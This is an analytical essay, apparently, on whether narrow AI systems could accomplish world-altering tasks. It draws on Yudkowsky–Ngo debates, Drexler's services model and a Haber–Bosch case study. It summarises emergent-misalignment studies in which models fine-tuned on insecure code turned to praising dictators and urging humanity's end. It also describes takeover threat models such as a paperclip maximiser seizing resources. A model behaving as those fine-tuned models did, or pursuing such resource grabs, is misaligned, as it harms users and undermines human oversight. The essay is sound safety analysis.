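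A simple objective can produce a narrow or a broad system, depending on the environment. Evolution's objective was a single quantity, but animals had to solve many different problems to score well on it. Predicting the next word of a text is also a single task, yet doing it well across the whole internet takes some knowledge of law, cooking and chemistry. AlphaZero stayed narrow because nothing outside the board could affect whether it won.

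### Bensinger's argument from evolution

Bensinger's case for expecting general reasoners before narrow ones, written out as premises, goes roughly like this:

1. Human brains came to do all the hard sciences, although evolution never selected them for science.
2. In principle, one could build a narrow system that does all the work of one hard science and can't reason about the others.
3. Evolution nevertheless arrived at a general reasoner first, and whatever made this happen will affect engineers too.
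4. So in practice, engineers will find general reasoners that can do the hard scientific jobs before they find narrow ones.

He doesn't say what that shared reason is. He probably means that a search with no understanding of what it is building will find one general mechanism more easily than a special mechanism for each science.

Premise 1 is true of the species, but less impressive for any individual. Nobody does all the sciences, and becoming competent in one takes years of teaching. People also had modern brains for a very long time before anyone did modern physics, so the brain alone wasn't enough. Some of what our ancestors did also resembles science. For example, a hunter who worked out from a few prints where an injured animal went was inferring a hidden cause from its effects.

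We know only about the sciences that human brains can do. If some science needed a faculty that we lack, we might never have noticed it. A defender can reply that we would then expect to see many regular processes that resist every attempt to understand them, and there are few obvious examples.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, but even if a system is possible, training may not be able to reach it. For example, the networks that never learned the combined parity puzzle when trained on it alone had enough units to solve it.

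Premise 3 is the weakest. Evolution produced no narrow astrophysicist, but it never rewarded astrophysics, so this is very weak evidence about what a search that rewarded astrophysics would produce. Where evolution rewarded a narrow skill, it often produced a narrow specialist. Spiders build webs and bats navigate by echo, but neither can do anything else we would call engineering.

Evolution also works very differently from gradient training. Genes vary at random, and the variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common, without any calculation of which genetic changes would help. Gradient training calculates, for every connection in the network, whether strengthening it slightly would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the connections at once. It can therefore fit a network closely to whatever its developer measures.

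The small size of the genome may also have pushed evolution towards generality. The human genome has about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte of information, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection individually. They have to specify a way of growing and learning instead, and a compact method of learning tends to be useful for many things. Gradient training sets a network's connections directly, so it has much more room for special-purpose solutions.

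There is also a selection effect. Only a species with general intelligence can discuss how general intelligence evolved, so our own past would include it even if it almost never evolves. The fact that it evolved once is therefore poor evidence that it is easy to find.

Bensinger points out that engineers can deliberately optimise a system for mathematics or engineering, and have many tools that evolution lacked. He uses this to argue that AI will far surpass people at science. But the same freedom makes it easier to optimise a system for one science and nothing else.

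His conclusion may still be right. General models overtook more specialised systems in the mathematical and programming olympiads. This supports his conclusion better than anything about evolution does, but general models may not have the same advantages in every science.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

The argument from evolution would be stronger if a small change in the brain had turned an animal that could do no science into one that could do all of it. The forum essay *A central AI alignment problem* predicts a comparable change in AI, in which systems at some point take a "sharp left turn" and start to work well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have.

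Ngo explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees without any such leap. He points to accumulated culture, to humans' brains, which are several times bigger, and to small adaptations in motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry, that make humans much better at learning from others. He thinks chimpanzees never evolved those adaptations because they had no such culture to learn from. Knowledge accumulates only if each generation copies the last one accurately enough.

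Small improvements can have very large effects in a process like this. Carl Shulman made a related point about long chains of reasoning in a comment on Ngo's argument. If a thinker gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get a 100-step argument right about 0.6% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, this rises to 37%, and at 99.9%, to 90%. Someone who saw only the results might think the most accurate thinker had a faculty the least accurate one lacked.

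Ngo predicts from his account that a chimpanzee with the human adaptations for learning, raised in an equally rich culture, could do a range of jobs, mostly manual ones. He finds the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive, but admits that there are very few cases and probably a strong bias towards reporting successes. Nim, who learned signs but not grammar, is a less encouraging example.

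He predicted that an AI trained only to answer questions, and as good at it as a person, would find many real-world tasks very hard without further training. He compared this to teaching chimpanzees science, because in both cases the intelligence exists but has not been directed at the task. Another commenter, Beth Barnes, thought it quite plausible that predicting the world has much more in common with influencing it than living among chimpanzees has with doing science. Yudkowsky asked which limited set of questions could save the world without producing internal machinery that generalises dangerously.

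Developers now train general-purpose models directly on practical tasks, so no one has cleanly tested Ngo's prediction. If he is right, the objective matters a good deal, but it limits a system's habits more than its potential. A system rewarded only for scientific answers may be clumsy at manipulating people, but it would still have general intelligence, and a little training could redirect it to other tasks.

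Humans and chimpanzees also differ in brain size, instincts and culture, and their lineages split only once. That makes it very hard to tell which difference explains the gap in their cognitive abilities, and even harder to tell whether that difference has a counterpart in a network.

### Red cars and blue cars

Point 8 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI publishes on its website, gives an argument against narrow AI that doesn't depend on evidence about humans. Yudkowsky argues that the best algorithms for the problems we want solved, and the ones optimisation finds most easily, also solve problems we would rather the AI didn't solve. For example, he says you can't build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving a red car also works for a blue one.

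A system that can drive cars of other colours can clearly drive blue ones too, because steering, braking and reading the road don't depend on the colour of the paint. An engineer could add a check that stops the system from starting a blue car, but it would still have the ability to drive one, and would do so if someone removed the check.

A network can have one ability without another that looks similar. Michaud and colleagues pruned small networks so that they recognised even digits but not odd ones, and Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge while keeping nearly all its knowledge of biology. Recognising a 4 takes information about the shape of a 4, which is of limited use for recognising a 7. Whether two abilities can be separated depends on how much knowledge and how many steps the tasks share, and tasks that look alike may share less than one would think.

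The argument is much more doubtful for distant domains. A chess engine is superhuman at chess but can't drive a car, because its algorithm generalises only to other chess positions. So not every good algorithm for a hard problem carries over to all other hard problems.

Bensinger answers that AlphaGo only has to consider sequences of positions on a Go board, whereas a scientific reasoner has to consider states of the physical universe, which raises some problems that are different in kind. Yudkowsky adds in point 11 that nobody could let a system practise by failing a million times to build nanotechnology. A system that succeeds will have to apply abilities it acquired on something else, so it can't be a specialist in the way that a chess engine is. This is a good reason not to treat the chess engine as a model for every task, but "different in kind" leaves open how far the abilities would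 spread. A system that reasoned very well about molecules would probably be good at many kinds of chemistry, but it might know nothing about what makes people trust one another.

Some people extend the red-car argument to that case and say that nobody could keep an AI's ability to engineer nanotechnology while removing its ability to deceive and plot. One critic replied that mathematicians score higher than others on tests of autistic traits and have higher rates of diagnosed autism, apparently to suggest that great technical ability can go with weaker social ability. This evidence shows a difference of degree at most. An autistic mathematician can plan a journey, keep a secret and understand what a lie is, and so is very different from a mind that can do mathematics but can't plot. The extended argument is strongest for planning, which engineering and fraud both need.

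### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Experiments on language models have shown that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples to fine-tune models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

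In the standard test, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, being harmless and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open coding model from the Qwen family.

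In the controls, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also mostly stayed aligned if the user in the training data had asked for it for a security course. This code was almost identical to the insecure code that caused misalignment, so the difference must come from what the request implied about the person writing it.

Later studies have found the effect with other subjects and models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers in the same subjects. The educational control has been less reliable. In Nadaf's own tests on a smaller Qwen model,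 educational code produced at least as many misaligned answers as insecure code.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also checked whether the fine-tuned models' abilities had changed. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, leaving out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. If r is how often a model behaved badly before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, the shift is:

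(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A model that went from 10% to 55% would have a shift of 0.5, because it moved half the distance to the worst possible result. The last column below is the average change on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
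| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The models' behaviour often changed a great deal, but their abilities hardly improved, and two models lost more than five points. The two newest models were the least affected. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because the fine-tuning method reaches less of its unusual design, so it is too early to say that newer models are immune.

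### Why the lesson spreads

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which Domingues and colleagues describe as still contested. The best known is that a model learns many *personas*, or kinds of character, from the human writing in its pretraining data, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona, which affects everything the model writes.

Nadaf looked for such a persona in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same text twice, once as the words of a dangerously reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this pattern of activity while fine-tuning the model on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern made almost no difference. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good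 evidence that the model already contained what the fine-tuning drew on. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment didn't separate the narrow lesson from its broad effects.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the training data therefore seems to matter as well as its content.

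Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. For 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of each question was from the average for the training prompts. The further away a question was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. That figure is slightly inflated because it uses the best layer of each network, but they found the same pattern across many layers. They also rewrote the training data, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, and found that harmful content caused much less misalignment as code than as advice.

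On this account, what a model learns in fine-tuning spreads to whatever it already represents as similar, and the effect weakens as similarity decreases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this fairly well, reporting that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Some of the effect may also come from accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misalignment that seemed to vanish after a few good examples, until the researchers found that the good and bad answers had differed in length.

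Zhang and colleagues also tried various training schedules but didn't find a convincing example of a model that had learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite other work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, this resembles Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars, since the solution that is easiest to reach in training also affects behavior outside the task.

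The resemblance is limited because emergent misalignment is a change in how a model uses abilities it already has. It is therefore not evidence that narrow data can produce broad capability. All these models could write about dictators, crime and medicine before they were fine-tuned. A network trained from random weights on only the 6,000 pieces of code could hardly write about dictators at all. Emergent misalignment is a serious warning for anyone who plans to make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model, but it has no obvious bearing on AlphaZero, which has no behaviour outside its games for the misalignment to spread to.

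### Narrow skill, narrow knowledge and narrow goals

People who call an AI narrow may mean that it has narrow *skill* and can do only one kind of task. They may instead mean that it has narrow *knowledge* and lacks the facts about most subjects, or that it has a narrow *goal* and acts only to bring about one limited result. A chess engine is narrow in all three ways, which is probably why people confuse them.

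In other systems, the objective and the system's knowledge differ in breadth. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lacked some biological knowledge but could still use it when given a passage containing it. A general model with extra training in mathematics may get rewards only for correct proofs and still keep its knowledge of other subjects.

A narrow objective doesn't guarantee a narrow goal either. The objective is what the developer rewards, and the goal, if the system has one, is what it ends up pursuing. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet many people choose to have no children and devote themselves to music or mathematics. We can't assume the same will happen in a network, since gradient training differs from evolution in the ways already described. But the models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also picked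 up behavior that their training data didn't demonstrate.

A narrow goal can still be dangerous. The standard example in AI safety is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. As MIRI's page explains, such a machine would have reason to improve itself, perfect its technology and take control of resources, because all of these lead to more paperclips. It would need very broad skills to do any of that, and a paperclip machine that could only bend wire would be harmless. So a developer who relies on narrowness for safety needs the system's skills to be narrow, and rewarding something simple does not ensure that.

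## What a world-altering task demands

How narrow a system's skills can be depends partly on its task. Facts about tasks carry over from people to machines better than facts about minds do, because they depend much less on who performs the task. For example, hot hydrogen makes ordinary steel brittle, so a person or a program designing a high-pressure ammonia reactor has to deal with that.

### Closed and open tasks

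A task is *closed* if it has fixed rules, a clear score, and feedback that is quick and easy to get, and *open* to the extent that it lacks these. Chess is closed. Proving a theorem in a language that a computer can check has fixed rules and a clear test of success, though a half-finished proof may give little sign of whether it will work. Predicting protein structures has a clear score, but determining the actual structure in a laboratory is slow. Running a hospital is much more open, because the rules change, some results take years to appear, and people disagree about what counts as success.

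A computer can get feedback much faster than a person on some tasks, but not on others. A game of chess that takes two people an hour takes a computer a moment, because the whole game can happen inside the computer. But a trial of a new drug takes about as long for a machine as for a doctor, because the patients' bodies take just as long to respond. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million practice games of chess had been a laboratory test lasting a day, a laboratory running a thousand tests at once would have needed about 120 years.

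An accurate simulation can make an open task more closed by letting a system practise without acting in the real world. But somebody has to know enough about the real task to build it, and for a technology that doesn't exist yet, that knowledge may be most of what is missing.

### Why savants and game-playing programs excel at similar tasks

Savant skills such as calendar calculation lie near the closed end, and so do the games that narrow programs have mastered. One explanation could cover both. Nearly everything that affects the answer in a closed task is inside the task, so a learner loses very little by lacking other knowledge. A savant can name the weekday of a date without knowing why anyone is asking, and a chess program can play well without any information about tournaments. This explanation could hold even though the two kinds of learner differ in almost every other way. For example,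 savants can work out the calendar from a few examples, while AlphaZero needed millions of games.

Selection bias alone could produce the same pattern. Psychologists notice savant skills they can score, much as AI researchers favour grand challenges with a clear measure of success. A disabled man with an extraordinary gift for calming frightened horses, for example, might never appear in a survey of savants.

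But selection is unlikely to be the full explanation, at least for people. Someone who couldn't shop or cook for himself but ran a successful shipping company would be very hard to overlook. Companies would also pay a great deal for a program that could manage a business and do nothing else. The lack of such a program is weaker evidence, because a developer who wants to sell management software may find it easier to start from a general model.

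The pattern is probably real, although selection makes it look neater than it is. If so, savants and game-playing programs are evidence for narrow AI mainly on tasks near the closed end, and the dispute about narrow world-altering AI is about how close to that end the world-altering tasks are.

### Why a pivotal act might need an open task

In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts. Stopping every other laboratory from building a dangerous AI takes a lot of power, because the people in those laboratories don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. If a weak act were enough, somebody could do it today without AI. A pivotal act therefore requires a system that can work out things its users were nowhere near working out themselves. His example of a weak act is using a language model to post scientifically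 literate arguments on Twitter, which might be nice to have but would not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

Point 7 is about weak systems, but a narrow system can be very powerful at its one task. No biologist could have matched AlphaFold's predictions by thinking hard. Point 7 doesn't rule out a pivotal act that similarly contains one closed step far beyond human ability, with other steps that people can do.

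Point 11, about the cost of practising on nanotechnology, is more directly relevant. The obvious way to avoid that cost is to train the system somewhere safe, where it can fail cheaply, and then use it for the real act. According to MIRI's page, nobody knows of a pivotal act for which this would work. Pivotal acts lack quick, cheap feedback. A system couldn't make a thousand failed attempts to burn all the GPUs in the world, for example, because people would notice. Yudkowsky adds that people have looked for exceptions. Their failure to find one is some evidence that none exists, but anyone who found a good candidate might keep it secret, as Yudkowsky does with the act he would actually choose.

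In a September 2021 discussion with Ngo about AI's grand challenges, Yudkowsky said he was fine with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends, but not so fine with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could produce. He called these "different orders of problem" and said it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery offers a path to a pivotal act.

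There is good reason to expect that connection, since a proof depends on nothing outside mathematics and by itself usually changes nothing outside it. But there are exceptions. A fast method for finding the prime factors of very large numbers would break much of the encryption used on the internet, and anyone could check its answers by multiplying. Finding such a method is a closed task that could alter the world, though it would not stop anyone from building AI.

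### From theorems to experiments

In the first of their published conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a case where proving one theorem would be enough to save the world. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He thought developers could then plausibly succeed by building a system that had memorised many fairly shallow patterns from practice on proofs, and letting it search very widely. He said that if anyone found a real pivotal act that involved only mathematics, it would immediately become the obvious thing to work on.

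He and Ngo then went through the reasons why science is harder than proving theorems:

- A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge most scientific results.
- A scientist has to make up hypotheses about the real world, so a system that does science has to model the real world at all.
- A scientist often has to think up experiments. That means planning, and searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

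Some science involves less of this. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that only analyses data from a particle collider that other people built and ran. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be less dangerous than active science, though more dangerous than mathematics, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that ability. Their example shows that "science" is too broad a category for this debate, because finding a pattern in a finished data set is much closer to chess than deciding which machine to build next is.

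*Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* (2022) describes in more detail what inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky mentions discarding generalisations that governed earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask. The system would have to do this in unfamiliar domains where a billion practice examples would be impractical to simulate. He says AlphaFold does very little of this because it lacks the necessary concepts and any machinery for inventing or using them.

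Ngo found this fairly persuasive but expected people to think of increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. For instance, if one system lacked simulations to practise on, developers could train another to help supply them. Yudkowsky replied that this can't work when there are too few real examples to train the second system either. AlphaFold's history supports both views in part. Its developers added some of its own predictions to the training data, but only after starting from a large archive of experimental results.

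Ngo also suggested that engineers could build early engines without relying much on deep principles. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until the mathematics of heat had been worked out. That claim is too strong, because Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, long before anybody had a good theory of heat, although James Watt's far more efficient engine drew on careful measurements of heat. Some world-altering machines have therefore come largely from tinkering. A machine made of a few thousand atoms would be much harder to tinker with, because nobody could see which part was sticking and file it down.

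Science also lacks a reliable score. Acceptance by other scientists is the obvious candidate, but Yudkowsky thinks universities already produce many respectable papers that add up to very little progress. He recalled that MIT students had fooled journals with computer-generated papers. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky's view is therefore compatible with narrow AIs writing papers that reviewers like, which makes it hard to find a test on which their predictions differ. A developer would also have trouble finding a good test, because a system rewarded for accepted papers might learn to write convincing ones without discovering anything.

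Both men thought in 2021 that mathematics was shallower than science, and AI's results since then in olympiads and on Erdős problems fit that ordering. The results fit less well with the idea that narrow AI would do this work, because general models produced many of them.

### Narrow systems as assistants

Ngo proposed that AI systems could do alignment research, the work of making AI pursue what people intend, before any system was able to take over the world. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, he argued that evolution hardly optimised human brains for science, so a system as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at seizing power. A developer could also leave out abilities that a research assistant doesn't need. For example, a system trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week,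 because it had never needed a long memory.

Yudkowsky replied that solving alignment would require a system to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered this work more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, so he argued that anyone who could get a system to do it safely should use the same skill for an easier pivotal act. He also doubted that a limit on memory would hold by itself. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on sequences of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000.

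Alignment research includes both closed and open tasks. Finding inputs that make a model break a particular rule is fairly closed, because a program can generate millions of inputs and count the failures. Deciding whether a much more capable successor will stay safe is about as open as a task can be, and a wrong answer may leave nobody able to try again. Narrow systems could help a great deal with the closed tasks, but Ngo's plan needs more than that if the open tasks are holding the research back.

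Yudkowsky ranks nanotechnology as the safer project partly because a system could in principle design it without thinking about people. In the same conversation, he guesses that any workable plan would consist almost entirely of keeping the system from thinking about dangerous subjects it doesn't absolutely need. Elsewhere, he asks why something powerful enough to invent nanotechnology would not notice that the world contains humans. These remarks are compatible if keeping a system ignorant of people is possible but would take deliberate and difficult engineering.

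Nobody has shown which decisive technologies require reasoning about minds. Designing a molecular machine could be purely technical, because the forces between atoms don't depend on what anyone believes. But machines sent to find GPUs would have to operate in buildings where people were trying to hide or defend the GPUs. So the need to reason about minds may depend on whether "the task" means designing the machine or using it successfully. A narrow system is more plausible for the design, but the design alone wouldn't change the course of events.

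### Drexler's many bounded services

Eric Drexler wrote *Nanosystems*, the book Yudkowsky used to indicate the sort of nanotechnology he had in mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a way to get enormous technical power without one system that does everything. He pictures AI as a large collection of services that each perform some task for people. Some of these services develop new ones. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, although no part would have to be an agent pursuing its own goals in the world.

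Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains the idea by comparing AI to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Similarly, one service might run political campaigns and another design rockets, and neither could do what the other does. Drexler expects that somebody will eventually build a dangerous general agent. He hopes that by then people will have superhuman services for spotting such an agent, planning against it and designing weapons to fight it. On this view, many bounded tools defend the world, so no one has to perform a single pivotal act.

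The Slate Star Codex review objects that many tasks need general intelligence. Someone planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, would have few past cases to learn from and would rely on common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. According to the review, Drexler agrees that such tasks may need a system that has a broad model of the world, reasons across many domains and learns as it goes. He still calls it a service because it need not be an agent. Drexler also argues in his report that developers can limit a system's purpose without limiting its knowledge of the world.

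That may be a good approach to safety, but it no longer relies on narrow skill for the hardest tasks, because a planning service with a broad model of the world is a general system with a limited job. On the Alignment Forum, Drexler responds to the objection that a set of separate services will either be too weak to matter or contain a full AGI in one of its compartments. He says the objection confuses his model of services with his argument that people can prevent superintelligent systems from colluding, an argument that does not assume limited intelligence. Evidence against narrow AI is therefore not necessarily evidence against his proposal. But even if his proposal works, it doesn't show that a narrow system could do a world-altering task.

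One claim in Drexler's report is directly relevant to narrow AI, namely that high-level design work breaks down into distinct subtasks that don't require an agent. We can use a real invention to test how far this is true.

### The Haber–Bosch process

The Haber–Bosch process makes ammonia, the starting point for most nitrogen fertiliser, out of nitrogen from the air. By common estimates, it supports the food supply of nearly half the people now alive. The reaction is:

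N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Four molecules become two, so compressing the gases favours ammonia. Heat speeds the reaction up but also shifts the balance back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. At 500 °C the balanced mixture contains only about 0.1% ammonia at ordinary pressure, and about 18% at 200 times that pressure. An industrial process therefore needed very high pressure, and a catalyst to make the reaction fast enough at a temperature low enough for much ammonia to form.

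The chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a working apparatus for making ammonia to the German chemical company BASF in July 1909. His best catalyst was osmium, which is too rare for industrial use. At BASF, Alwin Mittasch organised a search for a replacement, using small test reactors that let his team swap samples quickly. They scored each sample only by how much ammonia it produced, and by 1912 they had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials.

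This was a nearly closed task, and a narrow system could have done most of it by proposing the next sample, and perhaps running the reactors too. It would have had far less practice than AlphaZero, which played almost 7,000 games of chess for every test that Mittasch's team ran. The choice of what to test also mattered, because a program told to search only pure elements would have missed the answer. Pure iron was disappointing, but a sample of Swedish iron ore did remarkably well, and the team found that small impurities were responsible.

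Carl Bosch's work on the reactors was more open-ended. The first steel tubes burst after about 80 hours. His team found that hydrogen was seeping into the hot steel and reacting with the carbon that gave it its strength. Bosch then lined a strong steel shell with soft iron, which has little carbon to lose, and put small holes in the shell. The lining held the gas, the shell held the pressure, and the hydrogen that leaked through the lining escaped harmlessly through the holes. A narrow system might have tested alloys or calculated stresses very well. Bosch's move from asking which steel resists hydrogen to asking how to let it escape safely looks much more like the kind of thinking Yudkowsky has in mind.

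BASF's managers also had to risk a lot of money on a process that kept destroying its equipment. They then had to build a factory at Oppau, find enough pure hydrogen, train workers and sell the product. Soon after the factory opened in 1913, the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and the government wanted ammonia for explosives. The catalyst did not determine whether the ammonia would be used for fertilizer or explosives.

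| Part of the work | Where it lies | What a narrow system could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst search | Near the closed end | Most of it, once people had chosen a wide enough range of materials |
| High-pressure engineering | In between | Tests of materials and calculations of stress, but probably not the new design |
| Finance | Open | Estimates of cost |
| Deployment | Open | Control of temperature and pressure in the factory |

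These judgements are made in hindsight, which makes the catalyst search look tidier than it was. Before Haber, it was not obvious that the reaction was worth pursuing. This is also only one invention, and software can spread far faster than chemical factories. Still, the example gives some support to Drexler's claim about subtasks, because a valuable part of the work could be separated from the rest.

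It also shows how little time one brilliant component may save. If a part takes up a fraction p of a project's time and a machine does it k times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

If the catalyst search took a quarter of the project's time, a machine that did it a thousand times as fast would make the whole project only 1.33 times as fast. BASF worked on several parts at once, so the saving might have been smaller still. The factory opened about four years after Haber's demonstration, but in the conversation about theorems, Yudkowsky estimated that a pivotal act would have to happen within three months to two years of the first AGI. A narrow tool for one step could therefore alter the world and still be much too slow for a pivotal act.

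### Who supplies the missing breadth

None of the people in this story could have carried out the Haber–Bosch process alone. BASF brought together Mittasch, who knew about catalysts, Bosch, who knew about metals and machinery, and others who knew about money, farming and government. Specialists do change the world, but usually through institutions that supply the breadth they lack, and this is the finding about human specialists that holds up best.

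This depends on whether the work divides into parts and whether other people can use what each part produces. Unlike the evidence from savants, it doesn't depend on how a specialist's brain works. People can easily use a catalyst recipe without understanding it. A plan for making a superintelligence safe is much harder to use that way, because the people who receive it have to judge whether to trust it.

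Ngo expected people to do whatever AI systems could not, and argued that this would make the effects of AI more gradual. Yudkowsky said his own view included something like this. He pictured industries in which humans do most of the work and an AI does one thing, with owners who collect their profits and attempt nothing more ambitious. He may underrate such combinations. The Haber–Bosch process added one new technical step to an otherwise familiar chemical business and ended up feeding billions of people. But that took decades, which supports his doubts about anything that has to happen quickly.

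People may not keep this role. A general model can already read papers, write code and run specialised programs, so a company with a good program for finding catalysts has an obvious reason to let a general model decide what to look for and what to do with the results. According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler expected human researchers to use the output of AI services, and thought automating every part of AI research would be an odd project for anyone to choose. That project looks much less odd when one general model can do many of the jobs he assigned to separate services.

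Even if the narrow component is the same, the risks are very different depending on whether people or a general AI supply the other abilities the task needs. People can refuse to build what the system designs, though they are slow and may misuse it themselves. With a general AI, the organisation as a whole has the wide abilities that a narrow system was supposed to avoid. A law restricting general models, as Aguirre proposes, could keep people in charge of the open-ended parts of the work. Without such a law, a company that relied on people would have to compete with companies whose general models did the same work faster.
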